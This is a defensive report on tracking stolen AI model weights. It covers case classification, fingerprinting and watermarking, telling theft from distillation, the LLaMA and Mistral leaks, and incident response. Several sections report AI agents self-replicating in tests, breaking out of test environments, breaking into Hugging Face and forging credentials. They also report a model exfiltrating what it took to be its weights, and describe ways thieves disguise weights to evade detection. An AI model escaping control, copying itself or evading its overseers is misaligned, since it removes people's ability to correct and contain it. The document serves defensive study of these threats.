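The authorities closed the case without deciding where the rods were, and nobody has located them. Dominion (2002), which had bought the plant, accepted a $288,000 fine that the previous owner agreed to reimburse. The NRC imposed the fine for the failure to account for the rods and to report them missing in time, which was a violation wherever they had gone. The agency then assessed the danger at each of the two dumps and finished both analyses by April 2004. The NRC's *Long-Term Hazard of Millstone Unit 1's Missing Spent Fuel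 Rods* covers the South Carolina dump.

### Rules for changing a status

Four rules for reclassifying a case follow from the arithmetic and these precedents. Like the three-field record, they are a synthesis that no standards body has adopted. The main objection is that cases would never close. An organisation that opens 20 cases a year and resolves two would have 180 unresolved cases after a decade, and staff might stop reading the list.

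**Time alone never changes the classification of a copy's departure or whereabouts.** A copy that left in March still left in March, even after years of silence. A quiet period is evidence only to the extent that searches were made during it, as in the table of silent months. Cases can also become harder to resolve as logs expire, so the search that might rule out a departure has to happen early. Activity, however, can change with time. An observation that a copy was running in March is poor evidence that it was running in December, so "observed running" should carry a date and return to "unknown" after a fixed interval without a new observation.

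Under this rule, some cases keep the same status permanently. Keeping each one requires only a line in a database. If cases expired after five years, a company could clear its record by waiting and would lose its incentive to investigate.

**A case should be downgraded because a search found nothing only if the search had a stated probability of detection.** The record should give the routes searched, the period covered, the chance of detection on each route and the source of that figure. The lowest figure matters most, because a thief may have used the least-watched route. The best source is a test in which staff send dummy files of the right size out by the same routes and count how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, but with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. For the case that began at a 5% probability of theft,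 finding nothing would then lower that probability to between 0.3% and 2.3%.

The rule does not apply when new positive evidence justifies a downgrade. If a suspicious 70 GB transfer turns out to be a scheduled backup that never left the company's control, the reason for suspicion is gone, and investigators can withdraw "suspected" without another search. A search that finds nothing can never undo "confirmed", because the proof that the weights left remains.

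Few searches will be good enough to justify "ruled out". Showing with 95% confidence that monitoring catches at least 99% of departures takes about 300 tests with no misses. The objection is therefore partly right, and many cases will stay at "not ruled out". But the company can close some cases quickly, for example when records show that the intruder never had access to the weights or the key. It can also use the cases that stay open to identify where it needs better logs.

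**The record lists the end of an active search separately from the status.** Staff need to be able to stop searching, and most of the objection disappears once they can do so without claiming to know more than they do. A search field can read "active" or "ended", with the date, the reason and the person who approved the decision. In the Millstone investigation, the active search ended while the rods were still missing.

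The arithmetic can also help a company decide when to stop searching. In the example of the confirmed theft, monitoring has about a 14% chance of finding the copy in the first year. After three years without finding it, the chance of finding it in the fourth is about 3%. The company might reasonably move the staff to other work then and leave an automatic check running. It should write down what would restart the search, such as a model on sale with a matching fingerprint, the theft of a decryption key or a new compression method that undermines an earlier volume test.

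A manager could still end a search too early to save money and then call the case closed. A separate field can't prevent this, but it makes the decision visible in an entry such as "Confirmed, unlocated, search ended for lack of funds", which is rightly awkward to explain to an auditor.

**When a model becomes obsolete, its case drops in priority but its status does not change.** A competitor has little use for a model three generations old, so the owner can review the case every few years or stop reviewing it. The facts about the theft have not changed, and they may become useful again if investigators discover that the thief used the same route to reach a newer model. The case should keep its priority if the old model could help somebody build a weapon.

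Keeping a record for a model that nobody wants is nearly pointless in one situation, when the developer later publishes the same weights. Anyone can then download them, so finding the stolen copy would change almost nothing. The priority falls to zero, and the search can end the same day. The departure is still "confirmed" because somebody did get the weights out, and the company still has to find out how.

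## Recognising a stolen copy when it appears

A stolen model may turn up as a file on a download site, or behind a commercial service whose answers resemble the original model's. An investigator can examine every weight in a file, but can only send prompts to a service and study its answers, which the operator may have changed with filters or hidden instructions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which proposes a test for services, acknowledges that such tests have been less reliable than tests on weights, because a model's answers vary by chance between requests.

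### Testing a suspect file

The quickest check is to compare the file's hash with those in the copy register, but this recognises only exact copies. An altered copy still carries traces of its origin. Training starts from random numbers, and developers working separately start from different ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this difference to test whether two models had independent random starting points. The result is a p-value, the chance that independent models would be at least as similar as the two being tested.

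The calculation works because the units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so an investigator can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. If the suspect model is unrelated to the owner's, the owner's model in its original order should resemble it no more closely than shuffled versions do. If an investigator makes 999 shuffled versions and the original resembles the suspect model more than any of them, the p-value is 0.001, because this would happen one time in 1,000 with independent models. Across 21 public models, which make 210 pairs, the tests identified every related pair.

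A thief could defeat that test by shuffling the units of the stolen copy. The same paper offers another test, which pairs units in the two models by how they respond to inputs. It still works if the copy has been deliberately disguised or its architecture has been changed, and it can show which parts of the two models are related. Its p-values are not exact, but they behaved like exact ones in the experiments.

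Shuffling is not the only disguise. A language model's attention layers, which determine how much each token influences the others, contain two matrices, W_Q and W_K, that in the simplest designs matter only through the product W_QᵀW_K. A thief can pick any invertible matrix O, replace W_K with OW_K, and replace W_Q with O⁻ᵀW_Q, where O⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of O. The new product is

(O⁻ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(OW_K) = W_QᵀO⁻¹OW_K = W_QᵀW_K

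A thief can change every number in two matrices that a model multiplies together without changing their product, so the model gives the same answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examines this method as a defence, in which the owner keeps scrambling the weights so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. It found that an attacker can undo much of the scrambling by using the product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. Scrambling doesn't change these values, so an investigator can also use them to recognise a stolen copy that a thief has scrambled.

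*SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and the related eigenvalues. The researchers tested it by fine-tuning Llama2-7B to push its fingerprint away from the original, or towards that of an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7B. Even when fine-tuning had badly damaged the model, its distance from the original stayed below 17. That figure is on the method's own scale, so to interpret it an investigator would first have to measure the distances between models known to be unrelated.

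Methods differ in which changes to a model they can tolerate. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares the course of two models' internal computations, and tests this method after fine-tuning, compression, pruning (removing parts of a model) and merging (blending several models' weights). Its similarity score stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b tested, while the scores of two older methods that compare parameters, PCS and ICS, fell clearly on some of them. After compression, ICS remained reliable on most models but was unstable on OLMo-2-7b. Investigators should therefore use more than one test, and check that each suits the type of model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that file-based methods designed for language models were poor at identifying multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well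 as text.

A shared origin does not prove theft. If a company built its private model from a public one, every other model built from that public model is also related to the company's. The investigator then has to look for changes that only the private model contains.

### Marks for individual copies

An owner can put a different mark in each copy of its weights to find out which one a thief took. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested a forensic watermark that hides 128 bits in the weights, enough to record the time and the server or data centre a copy came from.

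The watermark spreads its bits across randomly chosen weights and shifts each one by 6/√R standard deviations, where R is the number of weights chosen. If 10,000 weights carry one bit, each moves by 6% of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect in any single weight. An owner who knows the secret pattern can add up all 10,000 shifts, and the total is six times the random variation expected in such a sum, so the bit is easy to read.

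Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one NVIDIA A100 accelerator. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole payload. A code with 64 check bits, like this one, can repair up to seven errors. If the weights hold only the payload and the check bits, 192 bits in all, an error rate of 3% means just under six errors, which leaves little margin.

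The researchers marked only one layer, assuming that others would behave similarly, and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The fine-tuning was also light. To restore a heavily compressed model, they trained it on a billion more tokens, over 800 times as many as in the fine-tuning test. The test therefore does not show that a mark would survive the method of theft the paper describes.

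To use such marks, the owner records each copy's payload in the copy register. If a leaked file carries the payload of the copy sent to an outside evaluator, investigators can start with the evaluator's systems and the dates when it held the copy. The mark does not show whether an employee or an intruder took the file. A thief who obtains two copies with different marks can weaken both marks by averaging the weights that differ.

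### Testing a model through its service

An owner can plant fingerprints in a model by training it to give fixed, unusual answers to a few secret prompts. Investigators who later suspect a service of running a stolen copy can send it those prompts and count the planted answers it returns.

Suppose the owner planted answers to 20 prompts, and an unrelated model would give the planted answer to each one once in 1,000 times. There are 15,504 ways to choose five prompts from 20, so the chance of exactly five matches is

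15,504 × 0.001⁵ × 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

or 1.5 in 100 billion. Including the chance of six or more matches barely changes the result.

The calculation depends on the rate of one in 1,000 being accurate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the owner needs about 3,000 answers from unrelated models with no matches. If the true rate is one in 100, five or more matches occur by chance 1.4 times in a million, about 90,000 times as often as at one in 1,000. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, but if the planted answers resemble one another, a model that happens to give one may give several.

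The prompts must have stayed secret, since anyone who knows them can train a model to give the planted answers. Investigators should also count how many services they have tested. With 10,000 unrelated suspects, the chance that at least one would produce five matches rises to 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the matches aren't a coincidence, the service may be forwarding its customers' prompts to the owner's servers rather than running a stolen copy.

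Altered copies may lose some of the planted answers, so the owner has to decide how many matches to require. The table compares three thresholds for the same 20 prompts.

| Matches required | An unrelated model passes | A copy that keeps each answer half the time passes | A copy that keeps each answer a tenth of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5,300 | 99.998% | 61% |
| 3 | 1 in 890,000 | 99.98% | 32% |
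| 5 | 1 in 65 billion | 99.4% | 4% |

Requiring five matches almost eliminates false accusations, but it would miss 96% of badly damaged copies. An owner could investigate any service with at least two matches and wait for at least five before accusing anyone.

How much of a planted fingerprint survives depends on what the thief does. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), a method that generates the weight changes from text, reports that its fingerprints still worked after compression and that most models kept them almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two public datasets. Merging may do more damage because it dilutes the marked weights. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) sets out demanding tests, including pruning, compression to four or eight bits, and merges in which the marked model contributes from 10% to 90%. The tests also include reworded prompts and different system prompts (the standing instructions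 that an operator gives a model), because an operator can change both without touching the weights. An owner can run the same tests on copies of its own model and set the threshold from the results.

Planted fingerprints help only if the owner added them before the theft. A checkpoint stolen during training may have none, in which case investigators need tests based on the model's natural behaviour.

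*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts that make a model consistently prefer one of two tokens. A long list of these preferences forms the fingerprint, and the test measures how closely the suspect model's preferences match it. If the service running the suspect model reveals token probabilities, the investigator can read the preferences directly. Otherwise, the investigator sends each prompt repeatedly and counts the answers. The investigator sets the threshold for a match using models known not to derive from the owner's. In trials with five base models and about 700 suspects, the method outperformed three earlier ones.

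*Stemma* (2026) warns that fingerprints based on particular responses can shift when someone adapts a model or changes its prompts. Instead, it compares the regions of inputs that lead a model to the same decision, and reports that this separates related from unrelated models more consistently.

Another natural trace comes from the order of the training data. A model tends to remember documents from late in training better than earlier ones. If the owner shuffled the documents, an unrelated model should not remember the late ones any better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) turns this into a test with exact p-values. An owner who wants an outsider to check the result can reveal the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles. However, the tests require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models.

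### Telling theft from distillation

A distilled model can resemble a stolen one because it may have picked up the same habits and preferences from the answers of the owner's model. A test for independence may therefore correctly show that a model is not independent of the owner's without showing whether anyone stole the weights. Planted answers to secret prompts are better evidence of copying, because a distiller is unlikely to have asked those prompts by chance.

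If investigators can get the suspect model's weights, they can usually tell whether it was copied or distilled by comparing them with the original's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* gives exact p-values that are valid whatever data the developers used. A student model that started from its own random weights should therefore appear independent of its teacher, even if it trained entirely on the teacher's answers. The comparison doesn't work if the owner and the distiller both started from the same public model.

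Some developers now watermark their models' text. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that Anthropic embeds watermarks in text from Claude models released since August 2026. Such a watermark generally favours certain tokens according to a secret key, and another model trained on enough marked text can pick up the same bias. The software that chooses each token usually adds the watermark, so a thief who runs stolen weights with different software would normally produce unmarked text. A trace of the watermark in a suspect model's answers therefore suggests distillation, or a service that forwards prompts to the original model, more than stolen weights.

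*Watermark Basins* looks for the watermark's trace in the student's parameters, where it appears as a faint shift that depends on the key. The method was tested on 1,200 students distilled from one 14-billion-parameter teacher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them when the watermark's choice depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier detector found 29% and 1.3%. The method also worked after compression, pruning and further training by trial and error. Even under the better conditions, it missed about a fifth of the students, so failing to find a watermark does not rule out distillation.

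Without a watermark, investigators can compare the suspect model with models whose history they know. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some models on a teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, and used the spread of scores to turn a suspect's score into a p-value. The test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, which allows a false alarm for about one in 50 independent models. The study was preliminary, with one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and suspects based on one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, study the case where investigators have the suspect's weights but can only query the teacher. Their experiments covered image models, so the results may not carry over to language models.

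### How known leaks came to light

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that they spread quickly online. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. 4chan users said they were running the model on their own machines. Boughedda, relaying Vice's report for Investing.com, wrote that Meta did not deny the leak.

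Nobody needed statistics to recognise the leaked LLaMA weights, because Meta and every approved researcher had the original files for comparison. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker also left a unique identifier code in the files, meant for tracking down leakers. If so, the code served the same purpose as a forensic watermark, although a code stored beside the weights is much easier to remove than one spread through them.

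The Mistral leak of January 2024 was harder to recognise because the public had no original to compare with the files. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on about 28 January. People noticed that its prompt format, the layout used for users' messages, matched Mistral's and that it scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning compressed to fewer bits. This was weak evidence, since anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name.

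Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". In the statement VentureBeat quotes, he did not say whether the watermark led the company to that customer. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether the leaker had compressed the files to avoid the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners a version that was already compressed, so the compression was no sign that the leaker had tried to hide anything.

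Mistral had retrained the leaked model, miqu, from Meta's Llama 2. Comparing miqu's weights with those of Mistral's private model could therefore have shown that the two were related merely because both came from Llama 2. To prove a leak, Mistral would have needed to find either the changes from its own training or its watermark in miqu.

The Fireworks breaches of October 2026 are the closest later case, but the public accounts do not establish that a complete private model leaked. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company found the damage through its own investigation, so it did not need a copy to appear in public. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that one customer, Notion, deleted all its data from Fireworks after the first warning.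 A customer that deletes a private model in this way should keep a copy elsewhere, because it needs the original to test a suspect file.

Some supposed leaks are unproven. In *numbat* (2026), an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, presented a 7.72-terabyte set of files as an unfinished checkpoint of an unreleased Anthropic model. burner22 argues that the codename appeared in an earlier leak of Anthropic's source code, that the design fits expectations and that the files are internally consistent, but a hoaxer could have arranged all of this. Anthropic could settle the matter by comparing the files with its own checkpoints. One of the 772 pieces might be enough, since a test that pairs up units can examine parts of a model separately. The page is a good enough reason to run this comparison, but not to record a theft before it is done.

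### What a result changes in the record

When investigators match a file to private weights and rule out a shared public ancestor, the departure status becomes "confirmed" and the copy they found becomes "located". Any other copies remain "unlocated". During the LLaMA leak, someone soon posted a link to an alternate set of the weights, and users in the Mistral discussion said people had already converted the leaked files to another format several times. Removing the first upload would have left those versions in circulation.

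A copy matched through a service should still be classed as "unlocated", because an internet address does not show which machine holds the weights. Its departure status should stay "suspected" until investigators have ruled out distillation and forwarding. The record should name the test and the checkpoint used for comparison, and give the number of suspect models tested and either the p-value or the number of matches.

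A negative result from testing one service barely changes the probability that the weights were stolen. Suppose that probability is 20% and, if they were stolen, there is a 1% chance that this service is running them. A test that recognises 90% of altered copies then has only a 0.9% chance of detecting the theft, so a negative result lowers the 20% to about 19.9%. Even as evidence that this service isn't running the weights, a negative result is convincing only if the test has worked on copies altered as heavily as a thief might alter them.

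## Copies that may be running on their own

A stolen copy may be running as an agent that nobody controls, but most ways of tracking one assume that a person or company holds it. An uncontrolled agent could move to another machine, make more copies, rent computing power or lie dormant until a date it has set. METR described this threat in 2024 as rogue replication and, according to Air and colleagues, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class.

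A recorded location goes out of date quickly when the copy can move itself. In experiments by Air and colleagues, an agent took 30 to 60 minutes to produce each new working copy. If every copy made one attempt an hour and never ran out of vulnerable machines, one copy would become about four in a day at a 6% success rate, and about a thousand if a third of attempts succeeded. The researchers measured both rates, in different tests and against easy targets. Neither figure is a forecast, because vulnerable machines with suitable hardware are scarce, but the two differ so much that nobody could enter a reliable count in the record.

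The record should give the number of copies that investigators have confirmed, with a date, and put any unconfirmed copies on the line for possible duplicates. It should count sets of weights rather than agents, because one inference server can run many agents at once. An idle process is not enough to classify a copy as "shown to be inactive", since the agent may have scheduled a restart.

### Where the agent and its weights are

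An agent outside its owner's control may not have taken its weights with it. What investigators have to trace depends on where the weights are running.

| Case | What to trace | Departure | Whereabouts and activity | What ends the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights running on outside hardware | The machines that hold them | Suspected, then confirmed once investigators match a copy | "Located" and "observed running" for each copy found, with dates; "unlocated" and "unknown" for any others | Verified destruction of every copy, which may be impossible to show |
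| Outside harness calling the model on its owner's servers | Credentials and accounts | Not ruled out, until someone shows that the agent had no route to the weights | Blank | Revoking every credential |
| Unauthorised instance inside the owner's network | Running jobs, accounts and unregistered files | Not ruled out, until checks cover the whole time it ran | Filled in if it loaded its own copy of the weights; blank if it used an authorised one | Stopping the job, deleting any extra copy and searching for others |

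Only the first case involves missing weights. In that case, the agent sends no requests to the owner's servers, so their logs contain nothing about what it is doing.

A harness is a small program, so it can be copied out over a connection far too slow for the weights. Once outside, it works only while the owner's servers respond to it, and each call to the model should appear in their request logs. Staff can cut it off by revoking its credentials if they find all of them, but the agent may have hidden spare keys or paid for an ordinary account with stolen money. It could also connect the harness to another developer's model. An agent would then still be at large, but the first owner's servers would no longer be running it.

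An instance inside the owner's network is harder to notice because no large transfer crosses the boundary. The network also already has the hardware and software to run the model. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks unauthorised self-copying may be more likely in such an environment. Staff can look for such an instance by comparing the jobs running on each accelerator with the approved jobs. If the agent loaded its own copy of the weights, a search of storage may also find a file that isn't listed in the copy register.

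### What agents have managed in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025 to test the separate skills that replication requires. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep access to them. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

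RepliBench scored those skills separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade reported results for the whole sequence, from breaking into a test server to starting a replica that answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. The Claude models were copying the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, not their own.

| Model running the agent | Copied the weights | Produced a working replica |
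|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56% | 33% |

OpenAI's models improved too, from a 0% success rate at producing working replicas with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do now.

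Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs but got a replica working in only six. On 20 of the 26 servers that held weights but no working replica, the agent had started the inference software, but the model never answered a request. Investigators who search only for models that answer requests would miss copies like these, and someone who later found the files might get them running.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a replica could copy itself again. Starting from a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, although each server had a different weakness.

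The targets were much easier to attack than a real company's network. Each had one simple flaw and no intrusion detection, and the agent knew its address. The agent also needed a server with powerful accelerators. The researchers think that finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Anthropic tested cheaper hardware in a study published on 12 October 2026. It ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Each box held two of the model's layers, and together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 25,000 words a day. One copy can therefore be spread across 15 addresses, and an investigator who seizes one box gets only a fifteenth of the weights.

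The team tested spreading separately, on eight simulated Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a published model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 ran on an outside server and installed a much smaller Llama model on each device rather than copying itself. No other openly published model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

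Small models could manage individual steps. Qwen3.5-9B set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware, and its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when it had notes from the previous attempt, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. No model small enough to fit on the devices can yet finish the whole sequence reliably, though larger models can finish it. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's estimate that small models will be able to do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That date may be too early for real devices, because the researchers left the simulated ones unlocked and called their result an upper bound.

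Persistence remains the least tested ability. Air and colleagues ended their chain after three hops, and Anthropic did not release a replicator onto real consumer devices, so neither result shows whether a copy could survive for months while people tried to remove it.

### Tracing payments, machines and traffic

An agent that rents its hardware has to pay for it, and larger models cost more to run. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100 accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost between $117,000 and $187,000 a month. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one older accelerator, which costs $730 to $1,460 a month, and a bill that small would attract little attention.

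Computing providers are in the best position to trace these copies because they hold payment details and login records. They can also suspend machines that the owner of the weights does not control. The owner can help by sending them file hashes and the addresses involved. However, hashes will not identify an altered or encrypted copy, and a provider may be unable to inspect a customer's storage. If several providers are hosting copies, they should suspend the machines at the same time, since an agent that loses one machine may move its remaining copies.

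Identity checks can stop an agent from renting hardware. Albeu reports that payment and identity requirements are still significant obstacles and that models had trouble with identity checks in RepliBench. But obtaining money and computing power were among the models' strongest areas in AISI's simplified tests, so providers should not assume the checks will keep working.

Defenders can't trace an agent on hijacked machines through its bills, so they have to look for its activity. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual load on accelerators, new inference software and network scanning as possible signs. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thinks these would expose most agents. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he says that sending 100 GB through a company network for each new copy would be easy to notice.

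O'Reilly's argument is convincing for an ordinary office network with reasonable monitoring, but weaker for a data centre that runs AI models, where transfers of this size are routine. Air and colleagues also cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, which is enough time for a chain of 240 copies at one an hour. Some agents in their tests avoided the large transfer by downloading the weights from Hugging Face. That works only for published models, so a private model would have to send its full weights every time.

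Home devices need a different approach because their owners rarely monitor them. Internet providers can disconnect customers with infected devices until they clean them. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that such quarantines removed 92% of infections by Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notification.

Anthropic used another such network, Kimwolf, to estimate how large an AI version could become. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Centrum.cz reports that a similar fleet could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined computing power of at most about 40 H100 accelerators. If quarantine cleaned 92% of two million boxes at random, almost every copy would lose at least one of its 15 parts and stop working. The remaining 160,000 boxes could still hold about 10,700 copies if the agents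 could reassemble themselves.

Public evidence, such as forum posts and internet scans, can add leads. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that this evidence alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Investigators also need to know whose model they have found, and fingerprints can help them identify it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised a US president on a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Attribution was a key need because it would shape the international response.

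### Measures of last resort

If copies spread worldwide and threatened large numbers of people, a government might consider much more drastic action. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

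Another option is to shut down the internet. The most practical place to start may be the root servers for domain names, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the US. If these servers were shut down, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an agent could use numerical addresses instead. Disrupting the routing of traffic would require control of backbone companies in many countries. Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites. Any of these measures would slow the copies' spread without removing the copies, and would severely disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services.

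The last is to release specialised AI programs that either use up the computing power the agent needs or hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, and warns that people could lose control of the hunting programs too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. He notes that if authorities know which data centre is running the copies, cutting its power would be a better option. That option requires the whereabouts field to name a particular site.

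### How likely an escape is

Private weights may be hard to steal this way because the machines that run an agent's commands are separate from those that hold its weights. An agent that escapes from a test environment would still have to reach a server with the weights, get them in decrypted form and send them out despite limits on outbound traffic. Over a connection capped at one megabit per second, sending even a 62.5 GB compressed copy would take almost six days.

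Evidence that models try to escape without prompting is also limited. Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated what it took to be its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that indicated it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%.

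Recent incidents make these barriers look less dependable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle". She argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that agents with the same motives will be much more capable within six months and will look for any remaining holes. Axios also reports that OpenAI saw signs as early as May that agents were breaking out of test environments. Those agents were trying to improve their test scores, not to survive outside, but the same skills could serve either purpose.

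Companies give replication less weight in their policies than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes replication among the capabilities that trigger ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI's releases no longer depend on it.

Separate servers and traffic limits are good reasons to doubt that a large private model has left the network. They are much weaker evidence against an outside harness or an instance already inside the network, because neither requires moving the weights out. After an escape, staff should therefore revoke credentials and check running jobs immediately, without waiting for the volume test. Traffic limits also protect a smaller private model less well. A 100-billion-parameter model compressed to 6.25 GB could pass through the same one-megabit connection in about 14 hours.

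## Incident response from first alert to periodic review

After an alert, staff have to act before they know whether any weights have left their systems. NIST's general guidance on computer incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61, revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. For model weights, the copy register belongs under Identify, encryption and traffic limits under Protect, and the rule about who may stop a test under Govern.

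Under the guidance, an incident is anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality of information. An intruder's ability to read the weights meets that definition, so staff can open a record without waiting for proof of theft.

When NIST published the previous version of its incident response guidance in 2012, organisations usually finished responding within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They leave out detailed procedures because these change too often and differ too much between organisations. The sequence below applies their functions to model weights, but it is a synthesis that NIST did not publish.

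### The steps, and what they can do about a stolen copy

| Step | What it can still achieve once a copy is outside |
|---|---|
| Open a record as "not ruled out" and name an owner | Connects later evidence, such as a file for sale, to the first alert |
| Preserve logs | May show which checkpoint left, when and where it went |
| Freeze and verify every registered copy | Shows what the thief could have taken and prevents further copying |
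| Revoke credentials | Stops the same intruder from returning for another checkpoint |
| Change encryption keys | Protects the remaining copies, but not the stolen one |
| Work out the most that could have left | Narrows down what the holder may have |
| Review on fixed dates | Brings new evidence to someone who can change the status |

The person on duty can open the record and name a temporary owner within the first hour. The owner must know who can stop a test or disconnect a server and how to reach them at night, but doesn't have to be the most senior person available.

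Staff should preserve logs next, because logs expire. If a company keeps traffic logs for 30 days and gets its first alert 25 days after an intruder arrived, it has five days before it starts to lose the record of the intrusion. Staff should turn off automatic deletion, copy the logs to storage the intruder cannot reach, and ask cloud providers and partners to keep theirs. Outsiders may also ask a company to preserve records. On 4 August 2026, a group of US state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to keep all potentially relevant material about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face.

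Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the intruder. Switching off a server erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's tools and keys, but leaving it connected lets the intruder carry on. Staff can usually disconnect the machine from the network, leave the power on, and copy its memory and disk before they rebuild it. If data is leaving, they should disconnect the machine first, even if some evidence may disappear.

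The company freezes the registered copies by blocking anyone from creating, moving or deleting one without the owner's approval. The block must also cover automatic clean-up software. Staff then check the register against what is in storage, including the hash of every copy. Hashing 40 copies of a 1.56-terabyte file one after another at a gigabyte per second would take about 17 hours, though several servers can share the work. Inference servers can keep serving customers from the weights already in memory, as long as the intruder has no access to those servers.

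Revoking credentials means cancelling those already issued and replacing anything that can create new ones. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole a signing key, which is used to prove that login tokens are genuine. Six days later, another internal model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Cancelling the first agents' passwords would not have prevented the second model from doing this.

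Many storage systems encrypt a file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key. Replacing the master key is quick, but it doesn't stop an intruder who already has the data key. In that case, the company has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key and re-encrypt or destroy every backup that the old key can open.

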